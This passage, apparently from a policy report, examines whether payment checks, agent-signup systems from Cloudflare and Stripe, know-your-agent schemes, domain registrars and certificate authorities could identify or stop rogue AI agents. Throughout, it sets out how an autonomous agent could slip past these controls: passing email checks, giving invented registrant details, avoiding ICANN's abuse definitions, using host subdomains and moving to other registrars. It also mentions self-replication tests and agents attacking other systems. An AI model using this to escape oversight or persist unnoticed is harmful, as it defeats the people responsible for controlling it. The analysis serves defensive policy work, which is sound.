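Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a US Senate subcommittee, plans a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy call it the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that developers and deployers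 should face strict liability when an agent's cyberattack causes death or serious injury, which means a victim would not have to prove that the company was careless.

Existing criminal law is hard to apply because it requires a guilty mind. Prosecutors using the main federal hacking law have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which the company could offer as a defence. One lawyer whom Johnson interviewed thinks this defence will weaken, since a company whose agents have already broken into other people's systems can hardly claim surprise when it happens again.

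Liability and identity checks would support each other in some cases. A victim can sue a reckless user only after finding out who the user is, and a cloud provider's records may be the best place to look. The threat of a lawsuit could also make owners more careful about leaving an agent running with an open account and a valid card. Neither measure does much about an agent that has no owner and runs on openly published weights. The only company to sue may then be one that released the model long before.

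In the reported testimony, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, came closest to addressing infrastructure. He asked Congress to update the law on sharing information about cyberattacks and to give utility operators a clearer federal contact during an attack. A similar arrangement for cloud providers would let one company warn the others about an agent it had just removed, even if nobody had identified the customer.

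## Payment checks and signup systems built for AI agents

Most American cloud providers have no general legal duty to find out who their customers are, but a customer who pays by card has usually gone through an identity check at a bank. Until recently, a person also had to fill in the signup form and enter the card number. In 2026 Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites and sells hosting and domain names, began letting AI agents open accounts and buy services themselves.

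### How a card carries the bank's identity check

Before an American bank opens an account for an individual, it has to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. Many other countries have similar rules, mainly to prevent money laundering.

A merchant that accepts the bank's card benefits from this work without seeing it. When a customer pays, the merchant's payment processor sends the card details through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines the payment, and may also report whether the billing address and security code match its records. Usually the only name the merchant has is the one the customer typed.

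A card payment therefore gives the merchant mostly a lead on who is paying. Investigators with a court order can ask the bank who holds the card, and the bank can cancel the card, which stops payments to every merchant. Merchants have reason to watch for stolen cards because they often lose the money when a cardholder disputes an online payment as fraudulent. Some banks, especially in Europe, also ask the cardholder to confirm an online payment in the bank's app, which involves a person at the moment of purchase. But later charges to a stored card, which include most cloud bills, often need no new confirmation.

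An agent can't easily get a card of its own. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that in conventional finance a software agent must open an account and pass know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering checks before it can trade with anyone. In practice, an agent that pays by card uses a card belonging to a person or company that passed those checks. The seller can assume the card has an identifiable owner, but the owner may not know about the purchase. A company card, like a corporate cloud account, may not show which employee or agent is using it. Some cryptocurrency payments don't involve a bank.

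### The protocol from Cloudflare and Stripe

On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol (a set of rules for messages between computers) that lets an agent open a Cloudflare account, pay for services and start using them. Cloudflare (2026) divides the process into discovery, authorisation and payment.

In discovery, the agent requests a machine-readable catalogue of the services that Cloudflare and other companies offer. The agent picks whatever fits its user's request, so the user may end up paying a company they have never heard of.

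The user has already signed in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity when the agent chooses a service. If no Cloudflare account exists under the user's Stripe email address, Cloudflare creates one without a signup form. If an account does exist, the user has to approve the agent's access through OAuth, a common standard for letting a program act on someone's account without giving it the password. In both cases the agent gets an API token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password.

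When Stripe vouches for a user's identity, it confirms only that somebody signed in to a particular account with a particular email address. Cloudflare does not describe Stripe checking a passport or driving licence for this purpose, so any stronger link to a real person probably comes from the payment card.

For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a separate token that Cloudflare can charge. The agent never sees the card number and, by default, can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

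Suppose Alice asks her agent to build a website for her bakery and put it on a new domain. She has a Stripe account but has never used Cloudflare.

| Step | What happens | Does Alice have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Alice signs in to Stripe and starts a project | Yes |
| Request | She tells the agent what she wants | Yes |
| Discovery | The agent finds Cloudflare's domain service in the catalogue | No |
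| Terms | Alice accepts Cloudflare's terms of service | Yes |
| Account | Stripe vouches for Alice, and Cloudflare opens an account and issues an API token | No |
| Card | The agent asks for a payment method | Only if Stripe has none on file |
| Purchase | Stripe sends a payment token, and Cloudflare registers the domain | No |
| Launch | The agent puts the website on the domain | No |

The user does not have to approve the domain purchase itself. Cloudflare says the agent will ask for input and approval "when necessary", which leaves much of that decision to the agent. If the user's card is already on file, they might not learn the domain's name until the site is online.

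### What the $100 limit does

Cloudflare presents the spending limit as a response to users' worry that an agent might buy dozens of domains. If each domain costs $10, the limit allows an agent to buy ten a month. But the limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent that bought from five providers could spend $500 a month.

Users can also raise the limit. When they do, Cloudflare suggests setting budget alerts, which warn about spending but do not necessarily stop it. InfoQ reported that after Cloudflare launched another service for agents that summer, the programmer Simon Willison complained that the company still had no hard billing caps for Workers, its service for running small programs. Cloudflare also does not explain what happens to a running service, billed by use, when its charges reach Stripe's limit. If the limit only blocked the payment, the agent's program would keep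 running, at least for a while, and Cloudflare would have an unpaid bill.

A monthly budget of $100 constrains an agent that carries its own model weights much more than it constrains a scaffold-only agent. If a data-centre GPU costs $2 an hour, running the model that needed two GPUs in the self-replication tests would use up the budget in 25 hours. A scaffold-only agent could keep a small server running all month for far less than $100. Its model fees might be higher than its server costs, and they could fall under a separate limit if a different provider supplied the model.

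### Temporary accounts

The Stripe protocol still needs a signed-in person. In June 2026 Cloudflare dropped that requirement for short experiments. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain that many agents now work in the background with nobody present to click through a login page. They write that an agent that needs an account "slams face-first into a wall built for humans" and may take its work to another host.

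When an agent tries to publish a program on Cloudflare without logging in, Cloudflare's software now displays a message about temporary accounts. If the agent goes ahead, Cloudflare opens an account, issues a credential and puts the program online at an address under Cloudflare's domain. The agent can keep changing the program. It also receives a link to give to a person, who can claim the account within 60 minutes by signing in or creating an ordinary account. If nobody claims it in time, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

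The Stripe protocol requires a human to accept the terms of service. For a temporary account, Cloudflare's software instead displays a notice that continuing means acceptance, and the agent continues. An agent has no legal standing of its own, so it is unclear who, if anyone, has agreed to the terms until a person claims the account.

Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists several limits on abuse. Software requesting an account must complete a proof-of-work check, a calculation that takes some computing time. The delay is short for one account but adds up for anyone opening thousands. The check is nearly the opposite of a CAPTCHA, since a program can do it easily and a person could not do it by hand. Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can create temporary accounts and applies other abuse checks that it does not describe.

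The accounts are also small. Each can hold one database of up to 100 megabytes and 1,000 files of about 5 megabytes, or roughly 5 gigabytes of files in total. That is far too little for the weights of a large model, and a temporary account has no GPU to run them on. The files of a scaffold-only agent would fit easily.

The 60-minute deadline is probably the strongest control. Abuse teams normally have to notice an account before they can close it, but Cloudflare deletes an unclaimed account within the hour even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. How well this works against repeated signups depends on the limit on new accounts, which Cloudflare does not publish.

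Cloudflare warns that anyone with the claim link can take ownership of the account, so a completed claim shows only that someone with a Cloudflare login wanted to keep the program. That login is subject to whatever checks Cloudflare applies to ordinary customers.

### The auth.md scheme

In May 2026 Cloudflare also worked with WorkOS, which sells login software, on the launch of auth.md, a scheme that lets agents open accounts using existing OAuth standards. Any online service can adopt it, so it could spread well beyond Cloudflare.

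Chatterjee and colleagues mention no spending limit or cap on new accounts in auth.md. OAuth would not supply one either. It defines how a program gets a token with limited powers and lets the service revoke the token later, but each service decides who can have one. The abuse limits under auth.md therefore probably depend on how careful each service is. A service could require a verified card before issuing a token, or it could accept any email address.

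### Easier signup and better records

Signup forms used to stop agents partly by accident, as when METR's 2023 agent got stuck on a web host's page. Cloudflare is now deliberately removing such obstacles. This may weaken control over agents less than it seems, because agents have become much better at using websites since 2023 and would probably have got past many of these forms anyway.

In exchange, the Stripe protocol gives Alice more control over an agent she does own. If she had given the agent her password and card number, Cloudflare might not have been able to tell its actions from hers, and she would have had to change the password and replace the card to be sure of stopping it. With separate tokens, she or Cloudflare can cut off the agent without disrupting anything else. The budget would also limit the damage if she lost interest and forgot the agent was running.

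She might not remember for a long time. Cloudflare does not mention a date by which she must renew her permission, and nobody has much reason to look at a forgotten agent that stays within $100 a month. Ronald Simons, the founder of Treenia, raised a similar problem with temporary accounts in a comment that InfoQ quoted, asking how anyone would establish ownership and accountability for infrastructure that agents set up and manage over long periods. A permission that expired unless the owner renewed it would help with forgotten agents, but it would also break some websites.

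The protocol does less against a rogue agent with no helper. Such an agent has no Stripe account of its own, so it would need to open one in somebody else's name or take over an existing one. A successful login proves little about who is using an account. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* reports that 41 percent of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. Many of these logins presumably came from the rightful owners, still using an old password, but the password alone cannot show which ones. A stolen login also becomes more valuable when it can open accounts at other companies without another signup form.

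The Stripe protocol is optional, however. An agent can still try the ordinary signup page at Cloudflare or another company, where there may be no $100 limit and no record that an agent was involved. The new records therefore mostly cover agents whose owners are willing to have them recorded. Some newer payment systems do not require identity. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that agents can use to pay for what they access, with identity optional, according to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026).

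### Who may vouch for a user

In the bakery example, Stripe is the orchestrator, the platform that vouches for a signed-in user so that the user's agent can open accounts with other companies. Cloudflare says "any platform with signed-in users" can do the same. For example, a company that makes a coding agent could send Cloudflare one request and receive a new account for its user and a token to operate it. Cloudflare itself plays a similar role when its customers want a database from another company, PlanetScale.

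Platforms differ greatly in what they know about their users. One may have a verified card and a phone number, and another only an email address. A rogue agent would need to satisfy only the least careful platform that Cloudflare accepts as an orchestrator, however good Stripe's own checks are.

A payment token narrows the gap, since it has to be linked to somebody's card or bank account. But Stripe sends the token when an agent buys a paid service, so an account that used only free services might never need one.

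Cloudflare has ways to manage this. It asks interested platforms to email it, which should let it turn some away. It could also drop an orchestrator whose users caused too much trouble, or cap the number of accounts each orchestrator may open. Each user gets an account with Cloudflare itself, so Cloudflare can close one account without cutting off the whole platform. However, it has announced no minimum identity check for orchestrators, and choosing them individually will be harder if other providers adopt the protocol. Cloudflare and Stripe plan to publish an official specification, which would be a natural place to set a minimum.

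The 2024 US draft rule would have required more than a login and a payment token. Orchestrators would have had to pass on much more of what they knew about the user, or Cloudflare would have had to ask the user directly.

### Know your agent

Banks and payment companies are trying to extend "know your customer" (KYC) checks to the software that acts for their customers. A "know your agent" (KYA) check is supposed to establish who runs an agent and what its user has allowed it to do.

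*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends that a service make three checks before it lets an agent do anything important. It should verify a digital signature from the agent's operator, the company that runs the agent. It should confirm that the user's permission covers this exact action and has not expired. It should also apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the user to confirm again. The user then gets a receipt and can challenge what the agent did.

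Web Bot Auth, a method Cloudflare proposed in 2025, already provides such signatures. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The operator's servers sign each request with the secret key, and the website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature with the public key. Websites previously relied on a program's network address and the name it gave itself, both of which a program can fake. In the programme that Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced, the platform that hosts an agent signs the agent's requests. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*.

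A seller can tell from a valid signature which platform sent the request, but not which of the platform's users is behind it or whether that user approved the purchase. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published drafts meant to fill this gap, but they are only proposals. In the IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), the agent's software sends a request that ties the agent to a user and sets a rule, such as a maximum amount per purchase. An authorisation server can check the user's identity with a trusted identity provider before it endorses the request. The seller still has to trust the identity provider, much as Cloudflare has to trust Stripe. According to another IETF draft, existing agent protocols provide no consistent way to verify an agent's identity and trace responsibility from one organisation to another.

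Most KYA schemes are still being tested. In August 2026, Hong Kong was starting to test ways to identify agents that act for bank customers (PYMNTS, *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows*, 2026). In September, the payments company Ant International was working with Visa and Mastercard on a common framework (PYMNTS, *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework*, 2026). In November, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) described pilots at Visa, at the business payment firms BILL and Billtrust, and at Kinexys, a J.P. Morgan payments business. These efforts all concern banking and payments. They would help a cloud provider when an agent paid through a participating company, but the provider would still have to decide what the agent could do with a server.

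Knowing who runs a bot or an account is a poor guide to how it will behave. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced ongoing checks on whether bots already verified by Cloudflare follow websites' published instructions for bots and slow down when told to. Cloud providers have a similar reason to keep monitoring a customer's account after signup, even if the customer's documents were genuine.

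### Hashed user identifiers

Many people may use the same agent platform, so a website that blocks the platform because of one abusive user also blocks everyone else. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) argued that such platforms hide their users from websites. Cloudflare wants websites to be able to recognise those users and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Cloudflare announced a coalition to take the problem to standards bodies but did not name the members.

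For now, Cloudflare suggests using its hashed User ID, which it introduced some months earlier to fight fraud. When a user logs in to a website that has switched the feature on, Cloudflare puts the username through a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input but is very hard to reverse. The website can then track that output across visits and block it. If 10,000 people shop through one agent and one of them is testing stolen cards, the shop can block that person's account without blocking the other 9,999.

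Cloudflare does not store the username as part of this service, and the same username produces a different identifier on each website. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* offers the feature only to customers on its enterprise bot-management plan, who have to opt in.

The identifier shows a seller that the same account has come back, but not who owns it or whether a person or an agent is using it, and it works only after login. Lee argues that following accounts is still better than following network addresses, because an attacker can change addresses easily but must work to create a credible-looking new account. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) adds that fraudsters increasingly use AI to get past checks on individual requests, which is another reason to examine an account's whole history.

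Hashed User IDs make sense for a shop with thousands of customers behind one shopping agent. A cloud provider gains less from them, because it already knows which of its accounts is running which server. It would benefit more from learning that a customer who opened an account today had one closed by another provider yesterday. The IDs cannot reveal this, because Cloudflare made them different on each website to protect users' privacy.

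Cloudflare has also proposed anonymous credentials that would let a website limit how much one user does, or block a malicious user, without identifying or tracking anyone. They would suit people with good reasons for staying anonymous, but they would not help a provider trace a rogue agent to its owner, because they are designed to hide the owner's identity.

### Agents that do not declare themselves

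Loosemore writes that KYA is "not a detector". It can check the evidence that an agent brings, but an agent using an ordinary browser in which a customer has already logged in sends no operator's signature. People's browsers don't send one either, so the seller can't use a missing signature to identify an agent. The hashed User ID doesn't help, because it comes from the username and stays the same whether the customer or the agent is clicking.

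A rogue agent running on a rented server may have no operator to sign for it. It would have little to gain from declaring itself an AI agent unless it could pass as somebody's authorised agent.

Honest agents have a reason to declare themselves. According to slides from an IETF meeting, systems that fight abuse treat automation as suspicious, and agents are "guilty by association". If most legitimate agents signed their requests, websites could be stricter with the remaining automated traffic. This argument for signatures is reasonable, but it works only if websites can still recognise unsigned automation, which is becoming harder as agents learn to use browsers the way people do. Cloudflare expects a visitor's intent to matter more than whether the visitor is a bot or a human, but it still considers detecting automation critical.

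Loosemore's other recommendation, to limit the action itself, does not depend on recognising an agent. A cloud provider could ask every customer to confirm again before renting their first GPU or buying their tenth domain in a week. Alice would then find out if her forgotten agent started to expand. If a rogue agent had opened the account with an email address and phone number it controlled, the confirmation request would go to the agent, and only the spending cap and the quota would still limit it.

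## How domain registrars check and suspend customers

Registrars mostly check new customers by asking them to confirm an email address or phone number, which an agent can do if it controls the mailbox. They must also suspend domains used for phishing and a few other kinds of abuse, but a rogue agent might do none of these.

Both duties come from contracts with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN accredits the registrars that sell generic endings such as .com and .org. These endings account for 63 percent of all domains, according to Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies domain abuse. National registries set their own rules for country endings such as .de.

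### From the order form to a working domain

To register a .com name, a customer picks an available name, enters their own name, postal address, email address and phone number, and pays. The registrar must check that these details have the right form, for instance that the phone number has a plausible number of digits. It must also check that the parts of the address match, for instance that the street is in the city given, but only where this is technically and commercially feasible.

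The registrar then has 15 days to verify either the email address or the phone number, according to ICANN. The customer has to respond, usually by clicking a link or typing in a code. If the customer doesn't respond, the registrar must check the details by hand or suspend the domain. OpenSRS, which provides registration services to resellers, sends verification emails on days 1, 5, 10 and 13 and suspends the domain on day 16.

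The domain can work normally during the 15-day verification period, and many abusers need it for less time than that. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues cite an average life of under six days for domains that one large botnet advertised in spam. To keep its domain longer, an agent would have to pass the check, but it would only need to read an email.

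Some registrars check earlier than the contract requires. For *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) tried to open accounts at 31 registrars and got as far as the payment page. Twenty-six registrars sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that the phone number worked. Seven noticed that a postal code was missing its last two digits. Two refused to sell names that imitated the login pages of well-known brands, and none objected to a name made of 20 random characters.

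ICANN's contract requires a registrar to suspend or delete a domain if the customer deliberately gave false contact details, but it does not require the registrar to check that the details belong to the person named on the form. The suspension rule may be the most useful one against a rogue agent with no helper, because such an agent has no truthful name to give and so has to register with false details.

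But somebody has to notice that a name is invented, and an invented name can look ordinary. Outsiders often can't see the name at all, because registrars offer to hide customers' details. Free privacy of this kind was available for about 97 percent of the phishing domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied. A registrar with doubts can write to the customer, who loses the domain after not replying for more than 15 days, but an agent that reads its email would reply. The registrar has the same duties when an agent buys the domain through an orchestrator, as Alice's agent did for the bakery.

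### The European duty to verify

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from December 2022, adds a legal duty to the contractual one. Article 28 requires member states to make registries and registrars keep an accurate and complete database of who holds each domain, including the customer's name, email address and phone number. These companies must have verification procedures, publish them, and answer lawful and justified requests for the data within 72 hours. The directive also covers non-EU companies that sell in the EU.

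Article 28 does not specify how strict the verification must be. The directive's preamble says companies should verify at least one way of contacting the customer, which is roughly what ICANN already requires. It also suggests drawing on electronic identification. Member states can require more. Denmark's registry, for example, already checks the identity of people who register .dk names.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by October 17, 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not reported fully adopting these laws. Germany's law came into force only in December 2025. The duty has therefore taken effect at different times in different countries, and where a country requires only a working email address, it would barely hinder an agent. The 72-hour rule may be more useful, since it could help investigators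 quickly find a negligent owner or a willing helper.

### What suspension does, and who can do it

When a registrar suspends a domain, the registry stops publishing it in the directory that computers use to find its server. Visitors can no longer reach the website by name, and email to the domain stops arriving. The server keeps running, along with any agent on it.

Registrars have long been able to suspend customers who break their terms of service. Since April 5, 2024, amendments to ICANN's contracts have also required them to act against domain name system (DNS) abuse. According to ICANN's *Advisory* on the amendments, a registrar with actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain for DNS abuse must promptly take steps to stop or disrupt it. Evidence is actionable if it lets the registrar reasonably conclude that the abuse is happening. One example is a screenshot of a fake bank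 page together with the page's full address.

In one ICANN example, a new customer's five-day-old domain shows only a copy of a bank's login page, and the registrar suspends the domain within two business days. In another, a phishing page appears on a car dealership's three-year-old site, apparently because somebody has hacked it. Suspending the domain would cut off the company's email and its franchisees' sites, so the registrar asks the owner to remove the page instead. ICANN sets no deadline in either example because it judges promptness case by case.

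| Company | What it can switch off | When it is well placed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | A domain that it sold | One customer is using the domain for abuse |
| Registry | Any domain under its ending | A botnet uses many domains from many registrars |
| Host | A page or a server | Somebody has hacked an honest customer's site |

A registry that finds abuse must either act itself or send the evidence to the registrar.

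### Why a quiet rogue agent may not count as abuse

ICANN defines DNS abuse as phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site) and spam that delivers any of the other four. An agent that breaks the law in another way, such as by running an online shop that never ships its orders, may fall outside this definition. ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* notes that the parties agreed to leave out abuses involving website content.

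An agent that copies itself does not necessarily meet the definition either. ICANN defines malware as software that runs on a device without the user's consent, but an agent that installs itself on a server it has rented is using the machine much as any customer would. A botnet consists of computers infected with malware, so a thousand rented servers running copies of the same agent would probably not be a botnet. If the agent broke into other people's machines, both terms could apply.

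A registrar could still suspend a quiet rogue agent for giving false details or under the registrar's terms of service. But it would need a reason to investigate, and reports about domains usually come from victims and security companies. An agent that sells honest translations and pays its bills may give no one a reason to report it.

### How often suspension happens

ICANN reports that in the first six months of the new rules it opened 192 investigations into DNS abuse and sent formal breach notices to one registry operator and one registrar. Interisle counted 85 million generic domains created in 2025 and found that 8.5 million of them were on security companies' blocklists by May 2026. It projects that the number bought by bad actors may be nearly twice as high.

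Nosyk and colleagues found that phishing domains lasted about an hour, on average, after appearing on a blocklist. Reporting them to the registrar made no visible difference. The 768 reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average, and the unreported ones lasted 61. But the study included only domains that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month, and registrars often don't act at all. Interisle, which also counted domains that nobody had suspended, looked at two top-level domains popular with criminals and found that only 7 and 16 percent of their blocklisted domains had disappeared from the registry's directory.

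Even a well-known bad customer can keep registering domains. In May 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on FUNNULL, a company that supplied infrastructure for online investment scams, which made it illegal for American companies to do business with it. Interisle found that FUNNULL went on to register thousands more domains, some through American registrars. The registrars presumably did not know who the customer was, since the sales were illegal. Registrars would find it even harder to recognise a rogue agent that nobody has heard of.

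### What draws phishers to a registrar

Phishers favour some registrars and top-level domains far more than others, and ICANN paid for the INFERMAL study to find out why. Nosyk and colleagues started with three lists of phishing pages from August 2023 to January 2024. To exclude hacked legitimate sites, they kept only domains that were at most 90 days old when they appeared on a list and that a registrar or registry then suspended. This left 14,474 domains from 31 registrars under 165 top-level domains. They collected 73 features of the registrars and top-level domains, such as prices, payment methods and identity checks.

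They merged and narrowed these to 14 features and fitted a model to the number of phishing domains at each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. A feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. The coefficient for an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software register domains or open accounts without using the website, was 1.60. Registrars with an API therefore had about five times (*e*<sup>1.60</sup>) as many phishing domains as otherwise similar registrars without one.

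| Feature | Change in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| API for registering domains or opening accounts | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each extra dollar of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% |

Each extra dollar of discount goes with 49 percent more phishing domains, so a three-dollar discount goes with about 3.3 times as many (1.49³ ≈ 3.3). People often quote the 49 percent figure as the effect of lowering the price by a dollar, as does the study's abstract, but the model's estimate for that is only 6.6 percent. Cheap domains still attract phishers. Nearly half of the phishing domains cost $2 or less. Their average price was $4.71, compared with $8.62 for harmless domains, according to ICANN's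 *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

ICANN warns that the 401 percent figure is a correlation and does not show that APIs cause abuse on their own. Registrar size may confound the result, because it is not among the 14 features and a large registrar may have both an API and more customers of every kind, including phishers. Some of the other results also look fragile. Free hosting was available for only 254 of the phishing domains. Free certificates were associated with 81 percent fewer phishing domains, but it is hard to see why they would put phishers off.

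A second model compared the phishing domains with about 15,400 harmless ones, which helps to separate what attracts phishers from what attracts customers in general. Discounts and restrictions still made a clear difference, but payment methods and the ordinary price no longer did. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by 1.3 percent, and restrictions lowered them by about 19 percent. These results still support restricting who may register, though the effect is much smaller than the earlier 63 percent.

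Phishers buy many domains and lose them quickly, so a dollar each adds up. A rogue agent might want only one domain for a year, so the price would hardly matter. Identity restrictions matter more than price to an agent with no human helper, if the registry enforces them well. ICANN contrasts Denmark's .dk, which checks identity and has little abuse, with China's .cn, which also checks identity but is still among the most abused top-level domains.

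### Where the spammers went after China's crackdown

China's registry once sold .cn names for one yuan (about 15 US cents at the time), and spammers bought them in bulk. From December 14, 2009, it required paper documents, limited registrations by individuals and checked applications. The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, or about $10.

Liu and colleagues traced what happened next, using three collections of spam and the registration records of 1,000 domains advertised in it. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately, but the total volume of spam did not change. They moved to Russia's .ru, which they had rarely used before, and by mid-January they were registering as many .ru names as they previously had .cn names. They kept using old .cn names in their emails for about six weeks, perhaps because they had stockpiled them.

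The price and the paperwork changed together, so the study cannot show which drove the spammers out. It does show that neither achieved much while spammers could easily get cheap domains with another ending. The same paper describes a large American registrar that began suspending illegal online pharmacies in 2010. The registrar suspended two-thirds of its 1,223 pharmacy domains in the researchers' sample, a loss to their owners. But about one in eight moved to another registrar, 100 of them within three days. More than nine-tenths of all the pharmacy domains in the sample had been with other registrars from the start.

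Liu and colleagues concluded that local action was likely to fail and that ICANN would have to impose stricter rules everywhere, such as requiring photo identification. A rogue agent could switch domain endings even more easily than a spammer, since it may need only one name and have no existing names to give up.

### Checking an abuser's other domains

ICANN is working on two rules that would apply to every registrar selling generic endings. Both are narrower than a photo identification requirement, which ICANN has not proposed. On December 11, 2025, the council of its Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops policy for those endings, voted to start a policy process on each rule.

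A registrar that finds a phishing domain currently has no contractual duty to check the customer's other domains, so an attacker can lose one and keep using the rest. The GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), dated August 18, makes eight preliminary recommendations. Under them, a registrar with actionable evidence of DNS abuse would have to investigate associated domains, unless the first domain belonged to an honest owner whose site had been hacked. The registrar would look for links such as a shared account, similar names or the same technical setup. If it found actionable evidence against another domain, the 2024 amendments would require it to act on that one too.

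The check would cover only the registrar's own customers, with no duty to ask other registrars. The registrar would use information it could already reasonably get, start promptly but without a fixed deadline, and keep records that ICANN could inspect. ICANN would review the policy after two years.

Interisle's work suggests that such checks would find many additional domains. Interisle started with blocklisted domains under four domain endings and found between 38 and 63 percent more that the same people had probably registered. For the two endings where it reported on suspensions, nobody had suspended any of these additional domains.

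The main worry is that registrars will link innocent customers to an abuser because they share a reseller, a privacy service or some technical detail. The draft tells registrars not to assume common control from such links alone and to use as little personal data as possible. Some members of the working group still thought relying on existing law was not enough, because some countries protect privacy poorly. Others wanted a precise deadline. ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents ordinary internet users, objected to the guidance on safeguards and to the recommendation on measuring results. The group reached full consensus on the rest of the draft.

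The draft then went out for 40 days of public comment. The working group still had to write a final report, which the GNSO Council and then ICANN's board must approve, so registrars had no new duty as of August 2026.

### Slowing down new customers who use software

The other process would set safeguards for new customers who register domains through an API. It had not begun by August 2026. The GNSO Council will decide when to convene it, depending on how the work on associated domains goes and who is available.

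About half of the 31 registrars that Nosyk and colleagues examined offered a free API without conditions. Twelve let software register domains, and four let it create accounts. GoDaddy, one of the largest registrars, has since limited some functions to customers who already hold a minimum number of domains or pay for a subscription.

ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) calls API access a significant contributing factor in mass registration by criminals, though not the root cause. It cites a suggestion from the NetBeacon Institute, which works on domain abuse, to slow customers down based on their activity instead of their identity. A registrar could check the account's age and any past reports of abuse, which NetBeacon considers easier and more reliable than verifying who the customer is. In its commentary on INFERMAL, ICANN prefers to limit APIs to known and vetted users.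 Either approach would inconvenience a new web design firm with legitimate reasons to register 50 names in its first week. ICANN has no power over prices, which also attract phishers.

This second process matters more for autonomous agents, although it is less advanced. The check on associated domains starts only after somebody has shown that a customer is phishing or doing something similar, so an agent with no demonstrated abuse would never trigger it. Limits on new API customers would apply before any abuse and whatever the domain was for. They would also work on a customer with no real identity, because a rogue agent can invent a name much more easily than a two-year history of good behaviour, and it would count as a new customer each time it opened an account.

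However, limits on APIs alone would do little, because an agent that can use a browser can fill in the ordinary order form. A rule meant to stop somebody registering 5,000 names in an afternoon may also let the first one through without delay, and one could be all an agent needs. A registrar could apply the same caution to every new account, but that would slow down nearly all of its new customers to catch very few agents.

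### Doing without a domain

A rogue agent that failed all of these checks could still run and copy itself using numerical IP addresses. It would mainly lack a fixed name. A server's IP address usually changes when it moves to another host, but a domain's owner can point the same name at the new machine. A fixed name would help customers find the agent again and help its copies find each other. Without a proper domain, strangers would also trust the agent less, and mail systems would be more likely to filter its messages.

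Many agents could still have a name without registering a domain, because web hosts often let a customer use a subdomain, an address under the host's own domain. Cloudflare's temporary accounts work this way. Criminals already make wide use of other people's domains. Nosyk and colleagues cite a count of more than 1.1 million domains involved in crime in the year to April 2023. Criminals had registered about 725,000 of these themselves, and the rest, about a third, belonged to other people.

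Registrars have almost no practical control over an agent that puts its page on a host's subdomain. ICANN points out that registrars and registries can suspend only the whole domain, so removing one agent's page from a large host would also take down the sites of all the host's other customers. The decision would fall to the host, which can delete the page and, if the agent is running there too, close its account.

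## What certificate authorities verify and can revoke

A certificate is a file, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that ties a domain name to a public key. When a browser opens a website, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The browser checks the CA's signature against a built-in list of CAs that its maker trusts. If these checks pass, the browser and the server encrypt the connection, and the address begins with "https".

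A site without a certificate still works, but anyone on the network between the site and a visitor can read or change the pages. Browsers also label it as not secure. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), of Google's Chrome security team, announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask for permission before opening any unencrypted public site for the first time. Users can click past the warning, according to heise online's *Chrome to warn about HTTP connections by default from 2026*, but an online shop that triggered it would probably lose many customers.

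An agent that only sends requests out needs no certificate of its own, because the company it contacts supplies one.

### How software gets a certificate by itself

Let's Encrypt, a free CA run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), created the Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME), a protocol that automates dealings with a CA. Version two became a proposed internet standard in 2019, according to the security company Sophos. If Alice's agent puts her bakery's website on a rented server, the process looks like this:

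1. Software on the server opens an account with the CA and requests a certificate for the bakery's domain.
2. The CA replies with a challenge, usually a random value.
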